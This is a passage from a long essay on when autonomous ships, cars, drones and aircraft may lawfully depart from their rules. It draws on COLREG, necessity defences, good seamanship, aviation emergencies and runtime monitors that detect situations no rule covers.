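Under the same judgment, a ship can resolve some conflicts without departing from the rules. A ship that must keep its course and speed may change its heading when its visible purpose requires it, and that purpose can include obeying other rules or avoiding a third vessel. The container ship caught between a tanker and a ferry could then probably turn to avoid the tanker without breaching its duty to the ferry, as long as its purpose was reasonably apparent to the ferry's crew. The ferry would still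 have to keep clear.

The aviation permission is wider, since it covers any emergency that requires immediate action. But under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses it to depart from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. Only the pilot in command has this permission, so an aircraft flying itself could not use it unless the law gave that role to someone or something.

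A driver who pleads necessity admits the breach and argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In *People v. Morris*, a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Sometimes the rule is flexible enough that a driver doesn't need this defence. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical", and the state's highest criminal court has said that prudently edging out to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist is not an offence.

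People use these permissions on the spot and justify themselves afterwards, but a manufacturer has to decide in advance when its machines will break a rule, and may learn of a particular emergency only after it is over. D'Amato and colleagues assume that the necessity defence can guide such decisions. That is reasonable, but it is less clear how a court would treat a company that had planned the breach. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) noted that there was no case law on who would be liable if an autonomous vessel collided with another vessel.

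### A failing drone and two speeding cars

Fisher and colleagues describe a failing drone that must either crash among people or cross a *geofence*, the virtual boundary of a forbidden area, into unpopulated land. By the usual tests, breaking the rule is easy to justify here, because the danger is immediate, obeying would be much worse, and the operator tells air traffic control what is about to happen.

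If there is an empty field on the permitted side of the boundary, the drone can lawfully come down there and has no excuse for crossing. An unpopulated area may also be dangerous to crash in, for instance if it contains fuel tanks. The drone cannot compare the harms if its map records only the boundary, so designers would need to store the reason for each geofence as well as its coordinates. Legal permission to cross also has no effect if the manufacturer has made the boundary a hard limit in the flight software.

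Fisher and colleagues compare two speeding cars, one that speeds to avoid a crash and one that has the wrong speed limit in memory. Only the first is a deliberate departure from a rule. The second car is following the limit it has stored, so the remedy is a better map or camera, not permission to depart from the rule.

Suppose a third car's software misjudges another car's path, and the car speeds up to escape a collision that was never going to happen. This case is harder to classify because the breach is deliberate but based on a false belief. Florida's test depends on whether the belief was reasonable, which for software presumably means how well the prediction system performs and what data it had. To tell the three cars apart, an investigator needs a record of the speed limit each car was using and any collision it predicted.

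In a footnote, Fisher and colleagues remark that German law does not let drivers exceed speed limits even in life-threatening situations, on the ground that nobody should endanger one person to save another. The statute does not support so flat a statement. Speeding in Germany is ordinarily a regulatory offence, and section 16 of the German *Act on Regulatory Offences* (1987) contains a general necessity clause for such offences. Someone who breaks a rule to avert an imminent danger to life does not act unlawfully if all of the following hold:

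- there is no other way to avert the danger
- the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm
- the act is an appropriate means

The clause makes no exception for speed limits, but the footnote's argument still matters to the weighing. A parent who races a sick child through a town centre puts pedestrians at risk, and calling an ambulance might have been safer, so the defence could well fail. The defence looks much stronger for a car that exceeds the limit for two seconds on an empty road to get out of a lorry's path. Fisher and colleagues may have been describing how German courts usually decide, but they cite no decisions.

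The Act is also relevant to the car with the wrong limit. Under the Act, someone who does not know a fact that makes their act an offence has not acted intentionally, but the authorities may still be able to punish them for negligence.

### The case for letting machines depart

A manufacturer that programs a machine never to break a rule can foresee that the machine will sometimes hurt people it could have spared. Norton Rose Fulbright argues that designers would normally give a ship's navigation system some discretion, because breaking a rule will sometimes be best and nobody can list all of those situations in advance.

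Researchers at Ford and Stanford have tried to define exactly how much discretion a car should have. Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and co-author of the paper, explains in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the project began with the question of whether this policy applied to automated driving.

D'Amato and colleagues answer that it does, but that the traffic code is only part of the law. Drivers also owe other road users a *duty of care*, meaning that they must act reasonably to avoid hurting them. California's jury instructions note that this can require swerving as well as braking. A driver who kept strictly to their lane and hit someone might therefore have obeyed the lane rule and still been negligent. From this the paper derives four principles:

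- The car must not breach its duty of care to one road user to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when no lawful action would avoid it, following the rule would do more harm, and the breach endangers nobody else.
- Otherwise it must obey every explicit rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

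The software plans the car's path about ten seconds ahead. The engineers give the car a *duty of care envelope*, the smallest acceptable distance to other road users given speed, road surface and so on, and a much smaller *collision envelope* close to its body. Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision. Before breaking a rule, the car must also predict that it can return to compliance, or reach a safe state, by the end of the planned path.

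Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the line. If another vehicle is there and crossing would breach the duty of care envelope around it, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

That second result is hard to accept in some versions of the case. A breach of the duty of care envelope need not involve a collision, so the car would hit the pedestrian rather than pass too close to an oncoming van. The paper also counts any collision as harm regardless of severity, so the car could not scrape another car's door to save a life. D'Amato and colleagues reply that people have a right not to be used to solve someone else's emergency, and that engineers should not calculate what each person is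 worth. This is a good reason not to kill a bystander to save a pedestrian, but a weak reason for refusing to frighten a van driver. Florida's balance of harms would seem to allow more. D'Amato and colleagues do warn that too large an envelope can rule out useful evasive action.

The principles do not permit breaking a rule for convenience. If a traffic code bans crossing a solid line without exception, the car must wait behind the parked van, and a manufacturer that thinks the ban is pointless should raise it with the regulator. If the code lets drivers cross to avoid an "obstruction", the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one and pass when it is reasonably safe. Fisher and colleagues are more permissive, suggesting that a system might consider driving on the wrong side of the road whenever something blocks its way and the other lane is safe. D'Amato and colleagues admit that the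 stricter view reduces mobility somewhat, but it lets regulators change how every automated car drives by changing the code, which they cannot reliably do with human drivers.

### The case against, and the replies

One worry is that a company under pressure to shorten journeys could gradually widen its definition of an emergency. In Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission have already consulted on smaller concessions, asking whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, edge through pedestrians or exceed speed limits within accepted tolerances. The road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart answered in *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019) that the vehicles "should never break the speed limit", and reported that most safety organisations agreed. Motorists generally supported exceeding it slightly in rare circumstances.

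The Stanford principles would also rule out a general tolerance for speeding, so the remaining disagreement is about imminent collisions. Even in those cases, an absolute speed limit would probably lead to few extra deaths, because braking usually prevents a crash better than accelerating does. An absolute ban on leaving the lane would lead to more, since swerving is often the only option left. To limit abuse, regulators could require manufacturers to report every departure from the rules and show that it was necessary, much as the law places the burden of proof on a ship that departs from COLREG.

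Departures from the rules also make a machine harder for others to predict. Bozzi observes that exceptions to COLREG challenge its aim of making navigation predictable through uniform rules. If a ferry's officers expect a ship to hold its course and it turns, their own correct manoeuvre may cause a collision. But strict obedience can also surprise people. COLREG lets the ship that should hold its course act once the other is plainly failing to give way, and a crew might reasonably expect it to. Predictability is a reason to keep departures brief and obvious, and to announce them where possible, as pilots do.

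The most serious objection is that a fault in shared software can recur in every car that runs it, whereas a driver who wrongly swerves across a line makes one mistake. If each of 50,000 cars mistook a shadow for a pedestrian once a year, there would be about 137 false emergencies a day. Under the Stanford principles, a car may swerve only if it can tell that the other lane is clear, so most of these errors would end in an illegal but harmless manoeuvre. The danger is greatest when the same fault affects both judgements, for example if low sun makes the car see a nonexistent pedestrian and miss a motorcyclist in the other lane. Testing the two judgements separately would not reveal how often they fail together.

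Strict obedience is also a decision that applies to every car in the fleet. If the software never crosses a solid line, any car running it will hit a pedestrian it could have avoided only by crossing one. The manufacturer therefore has to weigh how often its cars would swerve wrongly, and with what consequences, against how often they would fail to swerve when they should. For a system with poor perception, that comparison could favour a ban on leaving the lane, even though a competent human driver is allowed to.

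## The skilled human judgement that rulebooks rely on

No rule in COLREG explicitly requires a moving ship to keep clear of one at anchor. Watchkeepers keep clear anyway, and a court would blame one who didn't. *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of *good seamanship*, the sensible practice that sailors learn on the job. The regulations leave most of this practice unwritten, but one rule gives it legal force.

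### A duty without a list of contents

Rule 2(a) provides that nothing in COLREG excuses a ship, or its owner, master or crew, from the consequences of neglecting:

- the rules themselves
- any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require
- any precaution that the special circumstances of the case may require

Under the rule, a crew can't excuse its conduct by saying it obeyed every specific rule, but the rule doesn't require any particular action. It is a *residual standard*, a general duty that applies where the specific rules don't cover the situation. A court can therefore always decide whether a ship was handled acceptably, but the crew may not find out until afterwards.

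Margat and Stadermann, in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, point out that good seamanship has no universally accepted definition. They quote the scholar Trowers, who says the required level is that of "the average good master and crew" and adds that nobody has to show extraordinary ability.

In July 2018, a container ship leading a convoy of eight through the Suez Canal anchored in the channel after its engine failed. The canal authority had detailed rules, but Teare (2020) observed in *Sakizaya Kalon, Owners of The Vessel v Panamax Alexander* that none covered an engine failure in a convoy. The ships behind had to decide whether to slow down, anchor or tie up to the bank while a current of two to three knots pushed them along. The last three collided and ended up in a triangle across the canal, leading to claims of about US$18 million.

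Teare, a judge of the Admiralty Court in London, assessed fault by asking whether each ship had broken COLREG or fallen short of good seamanship. Both sides agreed that a ship about to tie up had to tell the ships behind it. One master admitted in evidence that he had assumed his pilot was doing this over the radio in Arabic.

*Denver Maritime Limited v Belpareil AS* (Baker, 2024) shows how a court finds out what good seamanship required. The case concerned a collision off Chattogram, Bangladesh, in November 2021. Two bulk carriers were anchored about half a nautical mile apart when one, the *Belpareil*, began to drag its anchor and drift towards the other, the *Kiran Australia*, while its engine failed to deliver the power the crew ordered. The ships avoided each other for most of an hour. Then the *Kiran Australia* fell back, the *Belpareil* moved ahead, and they collided.

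Baker sat with two senior mariners from Trinity House, who advise the court on nautical matters, and asked them in writing how a competent master would have responded. He then divided liability 70:30 against the *Belpareil*. The *Belpareil*'s faults included failing to warn its neighbour promptly, call for tugs sooner and drop a second anchor, according to Ega Legal's case summary, *Denver Maritime Ltd v Belpareil AS*. COLREG does not tell a ship when to do any of these things. The *Kiran Australia* was at fault for letting itself fall astern.

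The test is objective because it compares what the ship did with what a competent master would have done. Both masters had invented false accounts of the collision because they felt responsible for it, and Baker held that this had little bearing on whether they had been negligent. The law makes some allowance for people who react badly in "the agony of the moment" to a crisis that someone else created. A machine doesn't panic, so it is hard to see why it should get that allowance, although it too may have had very little time.

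The fatal manoeuvres took three minutes, but the trial took six days and judgment came more than two years after the collision. Baker still rejected part of the expert assessors' advice. In *Collisions*, the law firm Hill Dickinson asks whether courts should judge mariners by standards unavailable to them in practice.

Courts can also disagree about whether a case needs the residual standard. In the *Ever Smart* litigation, the trial judge and the Court of Appeal thought that good seamanship governed the other ship, the *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting for a pilot near the entrance to a channel. According to a later judgment published by The National Archives, the Supreme Court held that the ordinary crossing rule governed it instead. If courts can disagree about whether a specific rule covers a case, a ship's software could reasonably get the same question wrong.

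### Drivers and pilots

British criminal law judges drivers against a similar imaginary person. Until 1991 the most serious driving offences depended on recklessness, which led courts into difficult arguments about the driver's state of mind. A government review led by the lawyer Peter North recommended a test based on the driving itself, and the Road Traffic Act 1991 adopted one. Driving is dangerous if it falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and if such a driver would find the danger obvious. Driving that merely falls below that standard is careless.

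The legal standard of driving is the same for every driver. In *McCrone v Riding* (1938), the High Court held that a learner had to drive as carefully as anyone else, because the standard was "impersonal and universal". In *R v Bannister* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a police driver could not rely on his advanced training to show that his driving was safe. Britain now uses the same standard as a yardstick for approving automated vehicles.

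Pilots call this judgement *airmanship*. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines it as the "consistent use of good judgement and well-developed knowledge, skills and attitudes" to achieve the aims of a flight. This definition describes a quality of a person, whereas Rule 2(a) and the driving test describe conduct. The nearest thing to a legal threshold in American aviation is a ban on operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly in a way that endangers others. A court can apply that ban to a flight without deciding whether the pilot generally shows good airmanship.

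When software replaces a pilot, a regulator would probably do better to start from conduct than from attitude. An examiner can check whether a drone kept enough height to reach a landing site, but it's unclear what it would mean for the drone to have the right attitude.

People acquire all three kinds of judgement mostly by doing the job. International rules require a new ship's officer to have spent at least a year at sea in an approved training programme, or three years without one. Airline captains normally need 1,500 hours of flying. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) cites research in which experienced mariners understood COLREG about 15 per cent better than inexperienced ones. The difference is modest, but such tests measure knowledge of the written rules, and experience presumably matters more in situations the rules do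 not cover.

Britain sets no minimum number of hours for learner drivers, so a new driver may have met very few unusual situations. The law still expects them to drive competently and carefully. It can do this partly because a court looks only at what happened, so someone who has never met a flooded road commits no offence by being unprepared for one.

### How experts decide without a rule

The American psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how fire commanders make life-and-death decisions in under a minute. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) interviewed 26 commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. They asked about difficult incidents and identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently.

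The researchers had expected the commanders to compare at least two options. They found evidence of this at fewer than one in eight of the decision points. The commanders often denied that they had made a decision at all, since the right action had seemed obvious. Klein called the process *recognition-primed decision*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The expert recognises the situation as one of a familiar type. This brings to mind what to expect, which signs to watch, which goals are realistic and what people usually do.
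2. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out that action in the present case.
3. If the imagined action works, the expert does it. If it runs into a problem, the expert adjusts it or turns to the next action that comes to mind.

Klein's later book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a rescue team that had to lift a semi-conscious woman from the metal supports of a road sign beneath an overpass. The commander pictured the team fitting one type of harness and saw that they would have to bend her back dangerously. He rejected a second harness for a similar reason. Then he imagined using a ladder belt, and that seemed to work. When the team tried it, the woman slid out, because the belt was sized for a firefighter in a heavy coat. The crew of a ladder truck below caught her.

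This method finds an acceptable action quickly but does not look for the best one. It also depends on the quality of the expert's imagination, as the ladder belt showed. The study is limited because the commanders were describing events from memory, and people may not know how they reached a decision. It also does not show how often commanders were wrong when they confidently recognised a situation.

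In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for documenting errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting expert judgement. The environment must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Situations that the rules do not cover seem to fail the second condition, because hardly anyone meets the same one twice. Expert judgement can still be defended, because an unfamiliar situation usually has familiar parts. The captain of Flight 1549 had never landed an airliner on a river, but he had spent decades judging whether an aircraft would reach a given point.

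In *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasted two views of written procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest way to do a task, so safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is a resource, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it.

Dekker argues that operators can fail by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit or by adapting it with bad results. Investigators criticise the first as inflexibility and the second as a departure from procedure. Telling people to follow procedures more closely increases the first kind of failure, and telling them to use their initiative increases the second. Dekker would rather train people to judge when a procedure fits, and have organisations study the gap between their procedures and actual practice.

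Dekker's example of rigid adherence to procedures is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998 after a fire above the cockpit, killing all 229 people on board. In his account, the captain worked through the smoke procedures while the co-pilot suggested ways to land sooner. But Canadian investigators calculated that the fire spread so fast that the aircraft could not have reached Halifax safely even if the crew had begun descending at once. Following the checklist probably didn't cause the crash, though Dekker's argument about procedures still holds in general.

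### Three emergencies in the air

The NTSB tested the decision to land Flight 1549 on the Hudson by having pilots try the alternatives in a simulator. Of fifteen usable attempts to reach LaGuardia or Teterboro, eight succeeded. But in those runs the pilots knew the engines would fail and turned for the runway as soon as they did. When investigators added a 35-second delay to represent the time a real crew would need to understand the problem and choose, the only attempt failed.

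The first set of results alone does not show that the captain should have turned back, because the simulator pilots had knowledge that he didn't. An aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia would also have come down in a crowded city. The captain was choosing between an option with a fairly predictable bad outcome and one that might have ended perfectly or killed everyone on board and many people below.

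A machine would need less time to react than a person. If it recognised the loss of thrust in one second, returning might have been the better choice for it, even with the same aircraft in the same place. So a machine that copied the decisions of skilled people would not always choose well.

The NTSB found that the captain had let the plane's speed fall below what he intended, which made it harder to soften the landing and contributed to the fuselage damage. Investigators attributed the low speed partly to the strain of doing so much at once.

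The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had the opposite problem, with plenty of time but too much information. On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board had just left Singapore when a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments cut through wiring and pipes in the wing. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of alerts, each with its own procedure. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2013), the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them.

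Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, two of them for checks and one as a relief. They mostly followed the procedures but considered whether each made sense for an aircraft in this condition. For instance, they did not transfer fuel between tanks because they could not be sure the pipes were intact. In his memoir *QF32* (2012), the captain, Richard de Crespigny, recalls that he eventually stopped trying to track what had failed and asked what still worked.

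At first, the software that calculated landing distance gave no answer. The crew found that they had entered allowances for a wet runway, although the runway was dry. Without those allowances, the software predicted that the aircraft would stop with about 100 metres to spare, and it stopped with roughly that margin. On the ground, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The crew judged that using the emergency slides would be more dangerous than staying on board, so they kept the passengers on the aircraft while firefighters dealt with the fuel, and nobody was hurt.

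These were successes, which people write about more often than ordinary failures of judgement. In January 2000, the movable horizontal part of the tail jammed on Alaska Airlines Flight 261. The pilots could still control the aircraft and flew it for more than two hours. While talking to the airline's mechanics, they tried to free the jammed part with the electric motors that normally move it. It came free, and the aircraft dived about 7,000 feet before the pilots regained control. Roughly ten minutes later, the mechanism broke completely and the aircraft fell into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

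The NTSB attributed the crash to worn screw threads that the airline had not lubricated properly. It also warned that pilots without clear guidance might improvise troubleshooting and worsen the problem in an aircraft they could still control. The worn part might have failed anyway before the crew could land. But by attempting a repair, the crew risked an aircraft that was still flying, and they could not know how close the part was to breaking.

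The crew of Flight 1549 risked little by trying something untested, because doing nothing meant crashing, whereas the crew of Flight 261 still had a working, if awkward, aircraft to lose. A machine that improvises would have to tell these situations apart, which is difficult because the danger may be invisible, as the worn threads were on Flight 261.

### Whether seafarers want machines to have seamanship

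The legal tests concern conduct, so a machine could in principle pass them without thinking as a person does. Some lawyers doubt that COLREG allows this. Miyoshi and colleagues report the view of the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, that unsupervised autonomous ships would breach Rule 2 as it stands. Other scholars argue that the ordinary practice of *seamen* implies a person exercising judgement. But Rule 2(a) names the vessel and its owner as well as the crew, so the owner of a crewless ship could be held responsible for a precaution that its software failed to take.

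Miyoshi and colleagues, based at Kobe University, put the question to 130 pilots, captains and navigation officers between November 2020 and February 2021. Most worked for two Japanese shipping companies, though 40 were not Japanese. Their main answers bearing on judgement were:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should autonomous ships have to show seamanship? | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Should they be allowed to ignore the rules to avoid a collision in a critical situation? | 53.1% | 46.9% |
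| Does the duty to act "in ample time" need a number? | 43.8% | 56.2% |

The first two answers are hard to reconcile, because knowing when to depart from a rule is part of seamanship. At least 27 of the respondents must have wanted autonomous ships to show seamanship without being allowed to depart from the rules. Perhaps they wanted the careful part of seamanship, such as keeping a good distance, without the improvisation.

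Of the 61 respondents who opposed letting autonomous ships depart from the rules, 59 per cent chose the reason that these ships can respond only to situations they have experienced before, whereas people can deal with unknown ones. Only 16 per cent said the ships were worse than people at safe navigation in general. Several others wrote that a ship ignoring the rules would be unpredictable. Among the 69 in favour, the most common reason was that autonomous ships did not need to be treated differently.

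Fewer than half of the respondents recognised that COLREG already contains the principle of doing everything possible to avoid a collision in a critical situation, regardless of the rules. This surprised the researchers, because the principle paraphrases Rule 2(b). The result also weakens the survey as evidence about whether machines should have permission to depart from the rules, since many respondents may not have realised they already had it.

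The survey measures the opinions of a non-random sample, few of whom had encountered the technology. Their answers, especially those about unknown situations, could change as software improves. Their questions about autonomous ships may stay relevant for longer. Nearly 78 per cent asked how the ships would behave in heavy traffic with more than three vessels, where COLREG gives the least help.

### Turning seamanship into software

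A British project called MAXCMAS, which ran from 2015 to 2017, tried to write COLREG and the seamanship around it as instructions a machine could execute. Its partners included Rolls-Royce, Lloyd's Register and Warsash Maritime Academy. In *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules*, Salter describes how he explained the regulations to the programmers. He divided the sea around a ship into sectors and drew up tables showing which rule applied when another vessel appeared in each sector.

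The numbers then had to come from good seamanship. A ship needs about five ship lengths to turn through 90 degrees in an emergency. That takes about 16 seconds for a 35-metre ferry at 22 knots and over two minutes for a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots. The software therefore acted earlier for the bulk carrier, using limits that engineers could adjust for the vessel, the visibility and the type of encounter. If another ship failed to give way, the software waited until half the limit remained and then turned sharply or stopped.

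Salter had less success ranking the rules. He drew up a table of priorities, but mariners interpreted it in different ways, and he doubted that one table would satisfy them all. He resorted to sending difficult scenarios to experienced masters, collecting their answers and returning these to the group until it agreed on a plan. He concluded that masters shown the same scenario could each have a different view of what to do, and that a single master could have more than one.

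This makes "the average good master" seem a less definite standard than the court decisions suggest. That may not matter much to a court, which needs to know only whether the ship took one of several acceptable actions. For software, disagreement is a problem when two ships choose reasonable actions that conflict. Salter mentions a 1970 collision in which each ship could think the other had to give way, because the encounter could be read as either overtaking or crossing.

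Warsash ran the software through more than 300 assessed encounters, including recreations of real accidents and encounters with crews in neighbouring simulators. Solent University's *MAchine eXecutable Collision regulations for Marine Autonomous Systems* reports that professional instructors judged it as they would a human trainee, including in situations that required breaking a rule. The people in the simulators tended to turn earlier than the software, although engineers could change its settings to match. The trials are good evidence that software can handle many recognised problems, but weaker evidence about situations no expert had thought of, because experts designed the scenarios.

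Margat and Stadermann compare three approaches to codification: writing rules, training a model on examples of good practice, and combining the two. Written rules are easier to inspect but cannot capture everything that experienced sailors do. A trained model may pick up habits that nobody has put into words, but investigators may be unable to trace why it acted. The ranked rules of Verma and colleagues are an example of the first approach. The same researchers observe that officers describe good seamanship as stabilising the traffic as a whole, sometimes against a literal reading of the rules. A system that considers each pair of ships separately could miss this.

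Porathe suggests learning from the positions that ships broadcast automatically. Programmers could study when vessels in a particular strait start to turn and how much space they leave, and derive local values for "early" and "substantial". The data would also reveal local customs. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the ferry kept out of everyone's way, whatever the rules required, because it was so quick and manoeuvrable.

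But common practice is not always good practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court held that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A model trained on what tugs usually did then would have learned to sail without a radio. Someone would still have to choose which examples count as good seamanship, and Salter's masters show how hard it is to agree on that.

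Harder choices divide mariners even more. For *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues*, the Shanghai researcher He asked about 30 masters, officers, pilots, lawyers and officials what they would do if a small vessel blocked a large one in a narrow channel. Some masters said they would run aground to spare lives, and almost all the junior officers who answered also preferred grounding to a collision. But one respondent said the master of a fully loaded supertanker would ram the small vessel, because the tanker could barely manoeuvre and might spill its oil if it grounded. A model trained on these people's choices would have no single standard to learn.

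### Changing the rules or changing the machines

Porathe, who wants general rules and precise software, argues that ships and training change over time and that courts need room to interpret the law. He also expects that the IMO would refuse to certify a system that kept learning at sea, because it would want the system to behave in a predetermined way. This limits the comparison with people, since a junior officer gains judgement with each voyage, while certified software would stay the same until its makers updated it. An update could, however, pass one ship's experience to the whole fleet.

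Hannaford and colleagues showed 223 licensed deck officers the existing COLREG rules beside amended versions. One amendment used numbers to define when a ship may depart from the rules, based on a predicted passing distance of half a nautical mile, six minutes before the ships are closest. Another added "not making a nautical error" to the definition of good seamanship, which helps only someone who already knows what counts as an error. The officers generally opposed putting numbers into COLREG but supported small changes to terms and definitions. Officers with more experience were slightly more open to change.

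The two sides are closer than they first appear. In the Kobe survey, 44 per cent of respondents wanted a number for "ample time", but they offered figures such as 6, 8 and 12 miles, and some said they couldn't answer because it depended on the traffic. Any single figure would be too large for a busy strait or too small for the open ocean.

More restrictively, He argues that the IMO should not apply COLREG directly to autonomous ships until it has fully considered their safety. In the meantime, He would extend the distances over which pilots guide ships near the coast. That would keep skilled judgement where traffic is densest, but crewless ships would still meet crewed ones elsewhere, and each would need to know which rules the other was following.

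The stronger case for amendment concerns who owes the duty. One change that Hannaford and colleagues put to the officers would let a person ashore take responsibility for the ordinary practice of seamen. This would settle, at least on paper, whether a ship without seamen can comply with Rule 2(a). Margat and Stadermann note that the guidelines of ship-certifying bodies already tend to make remote operators, not the autonomous system, responsible for good seamanship. But if the ship makes its own decisions and the operator steps in only occasionally, the person who owes the duty may know nothing about the situation until after the ship has acted.

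## How a machine can tell that its rules have run out

A machine that meets a situation its rules do not cover can stop, ask a person or weigh principles, but it needs a trigger to start any of these. Fisher and colleagues assume such a trigger between the rules and the principles in their three-layer scheme. If the trigger misses an uncovered situation, the machine carries on with whatever its ordinary software produces, and if it fires in a covered one, the machine sets aside rules that would have worked.

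### Three questions that sound alike

- Is the input unlike the data that developers used to train the system? If so, engineers call it *out-of-distribution*.
- Is the system outside its operational design domain?
- Does no rule apply?

The answers often differ. Suppose the makers of the car with the three-rule toy rulebook designed it only for dry weather but trained its vision software on pictures from every season.

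| Situation | Unlike the training data? | Outside the domain? | No rule applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van shaped like a hot dog comes the other way | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line | No | No | Yes |
| Light snow starts to fall on a clear street | No | Yes | No |
| A flood hides the lanes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would flag the hot-dog van, which needs no special treatment, and miss the delivery van, which does.

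The first two questions can have different answers in real data too. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used lay within the domain they had defined, so they discarded the rest. If they had trained the software on the whole set, many images outside the domain would have resembled its training data.

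Dario and colleagues also distinguish a fourth question, whether the model is about to make a mistake. Models sometimes handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones.

### Checking conditions and rules

A domain monitor compares measurements with limits. For the runway software, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and banked by no more than 10 degrees. Checks like these are simple enough to certify. However, a monitor can check only what it has data for. The domain also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor in the experiment did not check the weather because the dataset had no record of it.

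*Runtime verification* checks a running system against a requirement precise enough for a program to evaluate, often consisting of a trigger, a required response and a deadline. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies it to controllers' procedures. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, so the researchers made test cases by altering real events, for example by deleting the required response or making it half a second late. NASA has flown drones with monitors that warn before a dangerous mode change, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, according to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026).

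A monitor that checks whether a system obeys its rules needs an additional verdict to detect when the rules do not cover a situation. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), which tests whether AI coding agents follow the policies of software projects, includes such a verdict. Each automated check first looks for anything the rule applies to, and if it finds nothing, it returns "inapplicable" instead of a pass.

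A monitor that found that no rule applied would have found a normative gap. Behind the delivery van, Rule 1 of the toy rulebook doesn't apply because nobody is directing traffic, Rule 2 because the lane is blocked, and Rule 3 because the line is solid. Checking whether each rule applies is the most direct test of coverage, and it needs very little computing power.

If snow hides the line, the verdict on Rule 3 should be "unknown", and the car should look again before concluding that it has met a gap. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) shows the danger of leaving this verdict out. In simulated faults across a network of devices, monitors that each had data only from their own device wrongly gave the all-clear in all nine incidents. A central monitor that used whatever data arrived did so in three. The method the paper proposes can return "unknown", but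 it did so at 26 of 69 checks with full reporting, and at all 69 when part of the data stream was missing.

The test is also hard to use with real rulebooks, because they contain general duties, such as proceeding at a safe speed, that always apply. A monitor that counted these duties would never report a gap, so designers would have to exclude them and decide which of the remaining rules are specific enough to settle a choice. They would also have to write each rule's precondition correctly, because the monitor would miss gaps if a precondition were too broad and report false ones if it were too narrow.

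Language-model agents usually work from prose policies, which have no formal preconditions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses a second model as a judge. The judge receives the rules, the facts and the official answer, and classifies the answer as following from the rules, contradicting them or concerning something they do not cover. *AppSci-Bench* then removes the rules that the judge relied on to check whether the answer no longer follows. The judge can still be wrong, because it has seen the answer and may invent a justification for it.

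People can also look for gaps before an agent starts work. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined two customer-service policies from a widely used test of AI agents and asked four questions about each clause:

- Does it cover this scenario?
- Does it deal with edge cases?
- Does it combine clearly with other clauses?
- Does it rely on something unstated?

Using only the policy text, this search found 15 gaps or ambiguities in an airline's policy and two in a retailer's. For example, the airline's agents may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they may upgrade its cabin. The policy does not specify whether an agent may upgrade the ticket and then change the flight. The retailer's two gaps caused no trouble because its software rejected the doubtful actions. False alarms are acceptable in such a search because each takes a reader only a few minutes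 to check.

### Scores and thresholds

Out-of-distribution detection turns each input into a number and compares it with a limit.

1. Developers choose a score, such as the brightness of an image.
2. They compute it for every training image.
3. They set thresholds that cut off the extremes, for instance the most unusual 1 per cent.
4. In operation, the monitor rejects any input whose score falls beyond a threshold.

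Dario and colleagues did this with four properties of an image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. They also built a domain monitor and a third monitor that checked for unusual values inside the runway-finding model. They tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images. The model made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of these images.

| Monitor | Images rejected where the model was wrong (% of all images) | Images rejected where the model was right (% of all images) |
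|---|---|---|
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Inside the model | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 |

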